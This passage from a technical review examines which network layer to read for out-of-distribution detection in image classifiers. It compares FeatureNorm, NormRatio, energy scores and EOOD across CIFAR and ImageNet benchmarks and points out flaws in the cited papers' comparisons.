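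With this score, the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 99.7%, so the last block of that network contained enough information to tell them apart. Removing the division lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.90% to 92.40%, and on an ImageNet network from 92.32% to 57.99%. Neither comparison changed the block, so a poor result at the last block may come from the score. *Mahalanobis++* expresses doubt about this family of scores and suggests that they might need special training schemes.

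The test images may have contributed too. Park and colleagues don't say in their main text which OOD datasets they used for the depth measurement. Their CIFAR-10 benchmark includes CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset that Yu and colleagues leave out. Three of Yu and colleagues' six datasets contain mostly simple images, which have low norms well before the last block, so a benchmark with more such images will favour earlier blocks.

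Skipping block seven is enough to explain how both results could be correct for the layers tested. Measuring both norms at blocks seven and eight of one network, on the same images, would show how much the other differences matter.

### Energy at every layer

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) tests each layer with the energy score instead of a norm. Liu and colleagues compute energy from the logits, but the formula works on any list of numbers. The paper applies it to the activations of each layer *l*, which gives one energy $E_l(x)$ per layer. With *T* = 1, activations of 3, 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of −3.44. The formula exponentiates each activation, so the strongest ones count for much more than the rest.

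They then report the result of the "Best Hidden Layer", a hypothetical detector that reads whichever hidden layer does best on the OOD data. The logits are excluded from the choice. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer beat the logits on all six OOD datasets:

| OOD dataset | AUROC from logits | AUROC from best hidden layer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 86.36% | 88.23% | 1.87 |
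| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 88.80% | 92.26% | 3.46 |
| Places365 (far) | 89.25% | 92.13% | 2.88 |
| Textures (far) | 89.47% | 93.50% | 4.03 |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 94.32% | 99.89% | 5.57 |
| House numbers (far) | 91.79% | 98.46% | 6.67 |

These values are averages over three training runs, and the best layer varied slightly from run to run. Chance differences between layers explain little of the larger gains, because the standard error of an AUROC is less than half a point with about 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution images.

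The choice of direction is a bigger problem. At the logits, familiar images have lower energy than unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana found the reverse in some hidden layers that did well, and they reported whichever direction worked, so a layer with an AUROC of 10% counts as 90%. A real detector needs a direction fixed in advance, and the right direction can depend on the images. In Yu and colleagues' norm profiles, for example, house numbers have smaller norms than CIFAR-10 images in shallow blocks, while shrunken LSUN scenes have larger ones. A detector that rejects small norms there would catch the house numbers but accept the scenes.

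On other training sets and architectures, the best hidden layer sometimes had a lower AUROC than the logits. EfficientNet-B7 is a convolutional network that doesn't use ResNet's design, and ViT-B-16 is a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each pair below gives the AUROC from the logits, then the AUROC from the best hidden layer.

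| Network | Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 87.58 / 90.25 | 91.21 / 96.00 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 80.91 / 71.57 | 79.77 / 86.08 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet-200 | 82.50 / 86.72 | 90.86 / 76.13 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 75.89 / 79.04 | 89.47 / 89.75 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-10 | 97.39 / 87.43 | 98.91 / 99.74 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | CIFAR-100 | 87.46 / 84.21 | 86.91 / 99.80 |
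| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet-200 | 75.02 / 78.83 | 86.53 / 93.02 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | 65.16 / 85.24 | 81.65 / 94.49 |
| ViT-B-16 | CIFAR-10 | 90.91 / 79.38 | 93.90 / 96.14 |
| ViT-B-16 | CIFAR-100 | 88.81 / 81.38 | 87.23 / 97.98 |
| ViT-B-16 | ImageNet-200 | 69.72 / 62.19 | 83.49 / 81.40 |
| ViT-B-16 | ImageNet | 62.93 / 74.06 | 78.71 / 88.43 |

The best hidden layer beat the logits in ten of the twelve far-OOD comparisons but only six of the twelve near-OOD ones. Guglielmo and Masana describe the exceptions as certain near-OOD cases, although the logits also did better in two far-OOD comparisons on ImageNet-200. The losses are more informative than the wins because both the layer and the direction were chosen using the test results. A loss therefore means that energy separated the images less well at every hidden layer tested than at the logits. A statistic other than energy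 might still have done better.

The tunnel experiments of Masarczyk and colleagues suggested that reading an earlier block would help less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The ResNets' far-OOD results fit this prediction, with gains of 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet, but their near-OOD gains were slightly larger on ImageNet (3.2 points) than on CIFAR-10 (2.7 points). EfficientNet-B7 contradicts the prediction more strongly, since on near-OOD data it lost 10 points on CIFAR-10 and gained 20 on ImageNet. Its logits scored only 65.16% on near-OOD data for ImageNet, which left more room for improvement.

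### How the best layer moves with the kind of shift

When the OOD images showed new classes, the best layers of the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 were mostly towards the end. Guglielmo and Masana also tested corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which show the training classes with added noise, blur, fog or other damage. For these images the first layers were also good candidates, presumably because such damage changes edges and local texture.

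The gains on corrupted images were much larger. Averaged over the 19 kinds of corruption, AUROC rose from 78.1% with the logits to 93.9% with the best hidden layer. On brightened images, it rose from 56.51% to 82.98%, and on fog from 71.30% to 96.70%. The smallest gain was on images blurred as if through glass, from 85.77% to 88.45%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the detector is for. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, these images are still in-distribution, so a detector that rejects every foggy or slightly bright photograph makes more mistakes than one unaffected by the corruption. An early layer may then be a poor choice even though its AUROC on corrupted images is high.

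### Two ways of using several layers

Since no single layer was best for every kind of input, Guglielmo and Masana tried two ways of using many layers. The simpler one collects the energies of all *L* layers into a list and compares it with the lists from the training images:

$$\mathbf{E}(x) = (E_1(x), \ldots, E_L(x))$$

An image can then look unusual because one energy is extreme or because the combination is unusual, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide for each layer whether high or low energy is the warning sign. The experiments measured how unusual a list of energies was in three ways: its Mahalanobis distance, the distance to its nearest neighbours, and the error of a small network trained to reconstruct such lists.

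None of the three beat the logits on average. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour version came closest, with 85.09% on near-OOD data and 88.98% on far-OOD data, compared with 87.58% and 91.21% for the logits. The Mahalanobis version beat the logits on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, but scored only 63.73% on Places365 and 66.53% on near-OOD data. In their text, Guglielmo and Masana attribute the gains on those three datasets to the nearest-neighbour version, but in their table that version scores below the logits on all six datasets.

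Their other approach retrains the network so that every hidden convolutional layer separates the two kinds of input. It needs OOD images during training, for which they used ImageNet. The loss at each layer pushes the energy of familiar images below −25 and the energy of the ImageNet images above −7:

$$\mathcal{L}_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E_l(x)+25)\big]^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[\max(0,\,-7-E_l(x))\big]^2$$

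A familiar image with an energy of −20 is 5 above its margin, so it adds 5² = 25 to the loss. An ImageNet image with an energy of −10 is 3 below its margin, so it adds 3² = 9. Familiar images below their margin and ImageNet images above theirs add nothing.

This raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 98.48%, compared with 90.42% for the best hidden layer and 84.86% for the logits of an ordinarily trained network. Classification accuracy fell from 82.33% to 78.20%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose to 94.06%, from 86.98% for the best hidden layer, and accuracy fell from 54.83% to 50.05%. Even the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was a weak classifier compared with the ResNet-18 of Park and colleagues, which reached 94.5% accuracy. A stronger classifier might gain less AUROC.

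The benefit didn't always carry over to corrupted images. The retrained network averaged 86.4% over the 19 corruptions, below the best hidden layer of an ordinary network. On Gaussian blur, motion blur, zoom blur and JPEG compression, it did worse than ordinary logits.

### Earlier sweeps with other statistics

Reading an earlier layer predates FeatureNorm. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) averaged the absolute activations in each channel and trained a one-class support vector machine on the resulting vectors. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training data without OOD examples. They repeated this at every layer and kept the one with the lowest detection error on an OOD dataset.

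Their argument resembles the loss-of-detail explanation. The last layer of their CIFAR-10 network sorted familiar images into ten clusters, so a detector had to distinguish unfamiliar images from all ten. At the layer they chose, the familiar images formed a single region, which is easier to draw a boundary around.

For VGG-16, the best layer was the second convolution when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the first max-pooling layer when it was trained on CIFAR-100. For a 44-layer ResNet, it was the thirteenth residual layer on CIFAR-10 and the ninth on CIFAR-100. Abdelzad and colleagues describe all four layers as low-level. However, a 44-layer ResNet has 21 residual blocks, so the thirteenth layer is past the middle if each block counts as one layer.

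On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector from Abdelzad and colleagues had an FPR95 of 7.93% against Tiny ImageNet, compared with 19.88% for ODIN and 36.15% for the maximum softmax probability. Against LSUN, the values were 2.49%, 8.72% and 27.83%. These comparisons change the statistic as well as the layer, so they don't isolate the effect of depth. The layer-by-layer errors do isolate it, and on the same network they were lowest at layer 13 for all four OOD datasets plotted. Abdelzad and colleagues concluded that the choice of OOD dataset hardly affects the best position.

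In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) reached the opposite conclusion with chest X-rays. They computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network, including each convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. In the first experiment, they trained a ResNet18 to tell two heart and lung conditions apart and made the OOD images by pasting a grey square or a white ring onto held-out scans.

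The squares were easier to detect in earlier layers, and detection was poor at the last hidden layer. The ring was easiest to detect at a different depth, and the combination of layers that worked best for one shape did worse on the other. Within a block, AUROC was generally higher after the ReLU than after the convolution or batch normalisation before it, so two detectors that read the same block at different points can get different results.

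Anthony and Kamnitsas then tested two real shifts. In one, they trained networks on scans without any medical devices and tested them on scans with pacemakers, after labelling half of the dataset's frontal scans by hand. In the other, they trained networks on scans of men and tested them on scans of women. The AUROCs were:

| Readout | Pacemaker, ResNet18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
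|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| All layers combined | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| All layers except the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Best single layer, chosen with OOD data | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

The last hidden layer was barely better than chance, and in ResNet18, including it in the combination lowered performance by six or seven points. The best layers were still fairly deep. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided each network into four consecutive parts and combined the scores within each part. In ResNet18, pacemakers were easiest to detect in the fourth part and unseen sex in the third. In VGG16, the fourth part was best for both.

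They propose running a separate detector on each of the four parts and rejecting an image if any detector rejects it. With thresholds tuned on both shifts at once, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images) of 71.40%, compared with 68.14% for the best weighted combination of layers. They present this result as an upper bound, since a hospital wouldn't have the OOD scans needed to tune the thresholds. Without such tuning, using four detectors can raise the false alarm rate, because a familiar scan is rejected if any one of them makes a mistake.

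More recent results on pretrained models are mixed. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that in a medical model trained on images and text, the best depth depends on the type of scan. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that single intermediate layers of pretrained models give small and inconsistent gains at best.

### Test images that favour particular depths

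The way researchers prepare an OOD dataset can matter as much as what it shows. The benchmark of Yu and colleagues includes two versions of LSUN, a collection of scene images, one cropped to small patches and the other shrunk. With VGG11, FeatureNorm had an FPR95 of 3.38% on the cropped version and 71.17% on the shrunken one. A small patch of a room often shows little more than a wall, while a shrunken picture fits the whole room into 32 × 32 pixels.

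Shrinking an image can also leave artefacts. If software keeps only some of the pixels without smoothing the image first, edges become jagged and fine patterns turn into noise. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) reported such artefacts in the resized datasets that many papers use, including LSUN. Park and colleagues use the corrected versions from *CSI*.

A shallow filter can respond to jagged edges whatever the picture shows, so a detector that reads it may be detecting artefacts from resizing. Their effect on a sweep depends on the statistic. They help a distance score or a one-class boundary at a shallow layer, because they make the activations unusual. They also help the Best Hidden Layer, which can use a change in either direction. They hurt FeatureNorm, because they add to the norm and make the image look more familiar. The same flawed dataset can therefore favour shallow layers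 in one paper and deep blocks in another.

This problem is most likely to affect the results of Abdelzad and colleagues. They found layer 13 best for all four of their OOD datasets, but they shrank the images in one, Tiny ImageNet, and used shrunken versions of two others, LSUN and iSUN. Resizing is a less likely explanation for the result on the fourth dataset, which contains images of house numbers. But those images are much simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, which could also help an earlier layer. The matching results on these four datasets are therefore weak evidence that one layer suits every kind of OOD input.

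Anthony and Kamnitsas avoid both problems by pasting shapes onto scans, so the ID and OOD images are the same scans without and with the shape. Their results show that the best depth can change with the pattern even when the rest of the image stays the same. But a grey square is artificial, so we can learn little from it about unseen classes.

CIFAR-100 is the cleanest test of whether a CIFAR-10 network can detect unseen classes, because both datasets come from the same collection of 32 × 32 photographs and should differ little in resizing and complexity. Guglielmo and Masana found the smallest gain for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, at 1.87 points, even with the layer and direction chosen afterwards. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer was about 10 points worse than the logits with EfficientNet-B7 and about 12 points worse with ViT-B-16.

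## Selecting a block without examples of unfamiliar data

Testing every block on OOD images finds the best one, but developers usually don't have such images before deployment. Yu and colleagues instead use altered training images, called pseudo-OOD images. At every block, they compare the network's response to a training image with its response to the altered copy. They then read the block where the response to the original is strongest relative to the response to the copy.

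### Shuffled tiles and NormRatio

The method cuts each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffles the nine tiles. A shuffled photograph of a car keeps its colours, textures and many of its edges, but no longer shows a car. Yu and colleagues chose such images because they expect unfamiliar inputs to be hardest to detect when they differ from the training data in content rather than in low-level appearance.

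They then compute NormRatio for each block $B_n$:

$$R_n = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{\text{FeatureNorm}(x_i;B_n)}{\text{FeatureNorm}(\hat x_i;B_n)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $\hat x_i$ is its jigsaw and *I* is the number of training images. Suppose two training images have norms of 6 and 5 at some block, and both of their jigsaws have a norm of 5. The ratios are 1.2 and 1.0, so the block's NormRatio is 1.1. The division cancels the scale of the activations, which makes blocks with different grid sizes comparable. The algorithm selects the block with the largest NormRatio, and the detector computes FeatureNorm at that block for each new image. The network doesn't change, so its classification accuracy stays the same.

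For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratios for blocks one to eight are 0.83, 0.85, 0.81, 0.85, 0.93, 1.02, 1.11 and 0.97. The algorithm selects block seven, the penultimate block, because it has the largest ratio. The ratio at block eight is below 1, so the network tends to respond slightly more strongly to scrambled images than to intact ones there.

Ratios below 1 in the early blocks probably come from the cuts between jigsaw tiles. Shuffling puts unrelated tiles side by side, which creates new edges that shallow filters respond to. An ablation by Yu and colleagues on WRN28 fits this explanation. The first block's ratio was 1.00 for images turned upside down, which have no cuts, and fell to 0.96 for 2 × 2 jigsaws, 0.83 for 3 × 3 and 0.74 for 9 × 9.

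### The selected blocks

Yu and colleagues report the ratios for every block of six networks:

| Network | Training data | Number of blocks | Selected block | NormRatio at selected block | NormRatio at last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 7 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| WRN28 | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 11 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 6 | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 16 | 15 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
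| VGG16 | ImageNet | 13 | 13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 17 | 17 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The algorithm selected the last block in VGG16 and MobileNetV3, so not every convolutional network has a weak last block. Always reading the penultimate block would match NormRatio's choice in only three of the six networks, although every selected block was among the last three.

Yu and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 architecture five times, and the method selected the same block every time. They also plotted NormRatio next to detection performance at each block, and the block with the largest ratio had the best performance. This supports the method directly, but only for the OOD datasets in their benchmark.

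NormRatio can help choose between blocks of one network, but it doesn't predict how well a network will detect unfamiliar images. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 had the highest ratio at its selected block but the lowest average AUROC, 91.18%. ResNet18 had the lowest ratio and an AUROC of 94.36%, and WRN28 reached 97.33%.

### Benchmark results on CIFAR-10

The largest improvement was on WRN28, where the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 28.65% with energy and 13.53% with FeatureNorm. Yu and colleagues report this difference of 15.12 percentage points as a 52.77% reduction, relative to energy's result. They also claim a 13.45% reduction over the second-best method on ResNet18, but they calculated it against energy (29.66%). ODIN was slightly better (29.14%), so the reduction over the second-best method was 11.9%.

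The averages hide a split between two groups of datasets. House numbers, textures and cropped LSUN scenes are mostly simple images. The other three datasets, shrunken LSUN, iSUN and Places365, contain busier scenes. Averaging the published FPR95 values within each group gives:

| Network | Score | Simple images | Busier scenes | All six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Energy | 27.84% | 31.48% | 29.66% |
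| ResNet18 | FeatureNorm | 12.79% | 38.55% | 25.67% |
| WRN28 | Energy | 28.34% | 28.96% | 28.65% |
| WRN28 | FeatureNorm | 6.13% | 20.93% | 13.53% |
| VGG11 | Energy | 39.56% | 53.36% | 46.46% |
| VGG11 | FeatureNorm | 12.28% | 66.41% | 39.34% |

On ResNet18 and VGG11, FeatureNorm was better than energy on simple images and worse on busier scenes. Its average was better because it gained more on the simple images than it lost on the scenes. A benchmark with more scenes could reverse the ranking.

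Places365 was the hardest dataset for FeatureNorm on ResNet18, with an FPR95 of 62.54% compared with 43.67% for energy. Its AUROC was also worse, at 84.62% compared with 90.29%. On WRN28, FeatureNorm had a worse FPR95 than energy on Places365 (48.69% compared with 39.08%) but a better AUROC (90.91% compared with 88.50%).

The Places365 result matters because these images are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images but differ in content, and Yu and colleagues built the jigsaws to represent unfamiliar images of this kind. They left out CIFAR-100, the clearest test of detecting such images, so their results don't show whether the selected block helps with near-OOD images.

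### Benchmark results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, FeatureNorm had the lowest average FPR95 on two of three networks. It reached 27.55% with VGG16, compared with 53.53% for energy, and 35.64% with MobileNetV3, compared with 49.39% for ODIN. NormRatio selected the last block in both networks, so the gains came from using FeatureNorm as the statistic and aren't evidence for moving to an earlier block.

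On ResNet50, where NormRatio did select an earlier block, FeatureNorm's average FPR95 was 35.45%. ReAct, which caps large activations before computing energy, did better at 31.43%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the order of layers inside ResNet blocks weakens FeatureNorm. They took the competing methods' ResNet50 results from an earlier paper rather than rerunning them. ReAct was far less reliable on the other architectures, with an average FPR95 of 98.88% on VGG16.

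Some errors in these tests may not be real errors. Yu and colleagues found OOD images that contain ImageNet classes, including a tench, a king penguin and a honeycomb. If a detector accepts such an image as familiar, the test counts that reasonable decision as an error.

The published tables compare FeatureNorm at the selected block with scores that depend on the end of the network. Both the block and the statistic change, so the tables also don't show how much the block alone improves detection. The block-by-block plots hold the statistic fixed and support reading a different block for FeatureNorm, but they don't show that other statistics would benefit from changing blocks.

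### FeatureNorm in a later comparison

In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared their method with others, including FeatureNorm. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used the same six OOD datasets as Yu and colleagues. For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they used images of plants and animals, scenes and textures as OOD data. Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC.

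| Network | Training data | FeatureNorm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 29.76 / 93.10 | 26.69 / 93.17 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 59.60 / 80.12 | 69.41 / 83.64 |
| WRN28 | CIFAR-100 | 63.93 / 76.92 | 69.04 / 84.96 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-100 | 60.39 / 83.80 | 59.85 / 88.20 |

Energy had the higher AUROC in all four cases, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was tiny. FeatureNorm had the lower FPR95 in both CIFAR-100 tests. Ye and colleagues also list WRN28 on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 13.53% and an AUROC of 97.33%. These values match Yu and colleagues' to the second decimal, so they are probably copied and don't count as a replication.

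The split between simple images and busier scenes appeared again. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, FeatureNorm cut FPR95 on house numbers from energy's 20.65% to 4.01%, but raised it on Places365 from 41.49% to 66.69%. On CIFAR-100, FeatureNorm's FPR95 was 21.02% for house numbers and 97.06% for shrunken LSUN. Random scores would give an FPR95 of about 95%, so FeatureNorm was useless for detecting the shrunken scenes at this threshold.

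Ye and colleagues don't state which block they read, so their results apply only to FeatureNorm as they implemented it. A poor choice of block could explain some of the weak results. Repeating the comparison at each block, and marking the one NormRatio selects, would show whether the problem is the score itself or how the block was chosen.

Results for the competing methods can vary widely between implementations. ViM is a detector that combines the logits with the part of the feature vector lying outside the main directions of the training data. On WRN28 trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 20.88% in the experiments of Ye and colleagues but 49.40% in those of Yu and colleagues. FeatureNorm's 13.53% is about 7 points below the first figure and about 36 points below the second.

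### Pseudo-OOD images other than jigsaws

A jigsaw is useful for choosing a block only if it affects the network much as real unfamiliar images do. Yu and colleagues checked how far the choice depends on the type of pseudo-OOD image by computing WRN28's NormRatio with eight types:

| Pseudo-OOD images | Block with largest NormRatio | NormRatio there |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred training images | 4 | 2.51 |
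| Training images turned upside down | 11 | 1.30 |
| 2 × 2 jigsaws | 11 | 1.24 |
| 3 × 3 jigsaws | 11 | 1.36 |
| 9 × 9 jigsaws | 11 | 1.39 |
| Gaussian noise | 11 | 1.25 |
| ATOM, an outlier-mining method | 11 | 1.39 |
| CNC, which combines image corruptions | 11 | 1.52 |

Seven of the eight led to block 11. The size of the jigsaw tiles did not affect the choice, even though 9 × 9 tiles are only three or four pixels wide. Noise was less dependable, and a single run might select another block, because its ratio at block 11 had a standard deviation of 0.22 over five runs and its average at block 12 was only 0.06 lower.

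Blurring led to the selection of block 4 because blurred images lack the fine detail that shallow filters respond to. They therefore produce small norms in the early blocks, as simple images do. An early block might be a good choice for FeatureNorm if every unfamiliar image were blurred or simple, but a detector reading block 4 would risk accepting busy scenes, which have large norms in shallow blocks.

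Blurred and upside-down images are also questionable examples of unfamiliar data, because Zhang and colleagues count both as in-distribution. Even so, upside-down images led to the same block as jigsaws. Like jigsaws, they keep most of the low-level detail but disturb the arrangement that late filters have learned to recognise.

Agreement between jigsaw sizes is limited evidence for choosing a block, because jigsaws are only one kind of disturbance and others may call for a different block. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's chest X-ray experiments, the best depth changed with the shape pasted onto the scan. A jigsaw also can't show whether a hospital's unfamiliar scans will contain a pacemaker or come from an unseen group of patients.

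Using training images for the familiar side of the ratio could also bias it. Research on neural collapse found that networks can produce more regular features on training images than on new ones. If a block's norms are also larger for training images than for new ID images, NormRatio will overstate how useful the block is for detection. Computing the ratio on held-out ID images would avoid this problem without requiring OOD data.

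### What an average ratio leaves out

Detection depends on how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, but NormRatio only averages ratios. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ. The AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}}-\mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ are the group means and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With means of 1.1 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC is about 92%. With means of 1.3 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, it is about 70%. The ratio of the means is larger in the second case, even though the first allows much better detection.

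NormRatio also compares each image only with its own jigsaw, while a detector applies one threshold to all images. Suppose two training images have norms of 10 and 5, and their jigsaws have norms of 9 and 4.5. Both ratios are 1.11, but the jigsaw with a norm of 9 scores higher than the training image with a norm of 5, so AUROC is only 75%. Norms are likely to vary between images in practice, because Yu and colleagues found that simple images tend to get low norms even when they are familiar.

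Variation can even produce a high NormRatio at a block that cannot separate training images from their jigsaws. Suppose one training image has a norm of 2 and its jigsaw has a norm of 1, while another has a norm of 1 and its jigsaw has a norm of 2. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25 because a doubling raises the average more than a halving lowers it. But both groups contain the same two norms, so AUROC is 50%.

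Computing the AUROC between training images and jigsaws at each block would avoid all three problems. It uses the same feature maps as NormRatio and adds little computation, but the result would still depend on how well the jigsaws represent unfamiliar images. The published plots suggest that the simpler average was enough to identify the best block in the networks Yu and colleagues tested. The differences between blocks in those networks may have been large relative to the spread.

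### Adding the norms of several blocks

Since NormRatio ranks all the blocks, a detector could use more than one of them. Yu and colleagues tried this by adding up FeatureNorm over the two or three blocks with the highest ratios. The average FPR95 over the six OOD datasets was:

| Network | Best block | Best two blocks | Best three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 27.69% | 21.08% | 24.80% |
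| WRN28 | 13.53% | 19.43% | 31.04% |

The single-block result for ResNet18 differs slightly from the 25.67% in the main benchmark, with the largest differences on cropped LSUN and Places365. Using a second block improved detection with ResNet18 but worsened it with WRN28, and three blocks were worse than two on both networks.

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results with three blocks to the overconfident last block. This fits ResNet18, where the ratios rank block seven first, block six second and the last block, block eight, third. It doesn't fully explain WRN28, where the last block, block 12, ranks second and so is already in the two-block sum. The further rise from 19.43% to 31.04% came from adding block 10.

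Adding more blocks raised FPR95 most for busy scenes. On WRN28, FPR95 for shrunken LSUN rose from 8.13% with one block to 15.99% with two and 36.71% with three. For house numbers, it rose from 3.83% to 6.03% and 13.26%. Block 10 may still respond to the shrunken scenes strongly enough to hide the difference at block 11.

A plain sum also gives more influence to blocks with larger norms, whether or not they separate the images better. For example, if one block's norms are around 100 and vary by 10, and another's are around 5 and vary by 1, the first block will largely determine the ranking. Dividing each norm by its average or standard deviation on familiar images would reduce this effect. The ablation doesn't test this correction, so it is evidence against adding raw norms but not against combining blocks in other ways.

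### Choosing a block by entropy

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, keep the jigsaws but replace the norm with conditional entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain or varied a set of values is. Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about one quantity remains after another is known. EOOD uses it to measure how much of a block's input can't be recovered from its output:

$$f^{CE}(x,l) = H(B^{(l-1)} \mid B^{(l)}) = H(B^{(l-1)},B^{(l)}) - H(B^{(l)})$$

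Here $B^{(l-1)}$ and $B^{(l)}$ are the feature maps before and after block *l*. Suppose a block's input takes four values equally often, so its entropy is two bits. The block merges these values into two equally frequent outputs, so the output's entropy is one bit. Their joint entropy is two bits because the input determines the output. The conditional entropy of the input given the output is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the uncertainty about which of two inputs produced a given output. If the block gave each input a different output, the conditional entropy would be zero.

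Real activations are continuous, so Yang and colleagues estimate the entropies from the distances between nearest neighbours, using the channels of a feature map as the samples. A larger conditional entropy means the block changes the information more. EOOD accepts an image as familiar if its conditional entropy at the selected block is above a threshold. The entropy of continuous values depends on their scale, so doubling all the activations would raise the score. EOOD may therefore respond partly to the size of the activations, as FeatureNorm does.

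To select the block, Yang and colleagues compute the gap in conditional entropy between each training image and its 3 × 3 jigsaw. The conditional entropy ratio of a block is the average gap divided by the largest gap:

$$g_i = |e_i - \hat e_i|, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{mean}(g_1,\ldots,g_I)}{\max(g_1,\ldots,g_I)}$$

Here $e_i$ and $\hat e_i$ are the conditional entropies of training image *i* and of its jigsaw at that block. The method reads from the block with the largest ratio. Despite the similar name, this ratio differs from NormRatio, which divides a familiar image's value by that of its jigsaw.

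The entropy ratio measures how even the gaps are, regardless of their size. If four images all have a gap of 0.1, the ratio is 1. If their gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratio is 2.5/4 = 0.625, although every gap is at least ten times as large. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of each gap. Suppose one image has an entropy of 5 and its jigsaw has 4, while another image has 4 and its jigsaw has 5. The ratio is 1, its highest possible value, but the images and the jigsaws have the same set of scores, so the AUROC is 50%. A single image with an unusually large gap can also lower a block's ratio, because the largest gap is the denominator.

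The formula nevertheless selected the block with the best average detection in both networks for which Yang and colleagues report the choice. In WRN28 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest ratio was 0.33, at block 10 of 12. In WideResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was 0.08, at block 12 of 16. For WRN28, the formula selected block 10 with jigsaws of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 tiles. A later method also uses entropy to choose layers, in models trained on images and text.

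### EOOD's results

Yang and colleagues compare EOOD with six other post-hoc methods. One of them, TFEM, limits features to a range typical of the training data. The average FPR95 values were:

| Network | Training data | EOOD | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 23.71% | 46.29% (TFEM) |
| WRN28 | CIFAR-10 | 21.81% | 28.06% (ODIN) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 43.40% | 72.44% (ODIN) |
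| WRN28 | CIFAR-100 | 45.67% | 58.88% (ODIN) |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 57.65% | 55.37% (TFEM) |
| WideResNet-50 | ImageNet | 59.83% | 63.94% (TFEM) |

EOOD had the best average in five of the six settings. On ImageNet-O, which Yang and colleagues treat as near-OOD for ImageNet, it had the lowest FPR95 of any method but still classified more than 80% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

The comparison is inconsistent in places. According to the text, the relative reductions in FPR95 for the two CIFAR-100 networks are 51.95% and 11.57%, but according to the table they are 40.1% and 22.4%. In the ImageNet results for VGG-16, the energy values on SUN, Places and Textures are the ones Yu and colleagues report for MobileNetV3. The energy values they report for VGG-16 are better on all three datasets. Neither mistake changes which method has the lowest average.

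FeatureNorm isn't among the competing methods, even though it uses the same jigsaws. The two papers do share several OOD datasets, and many of their results for older methods are identical, which suggests that the test images are the same. The published FPR95 values can therefore be set side by side:

| Network and training data | OOD dataset | FeatureNorm | EOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 3.83% | 11.68% |
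| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | Textures | 14.23% | 22.71% |
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 5.98% | 24.63% |
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | Shrunken LSUN | 8.13% | 32.75% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 8.84% | 22.58% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Textures | 24.62% | 34.47% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 62.80% | 21.54% |
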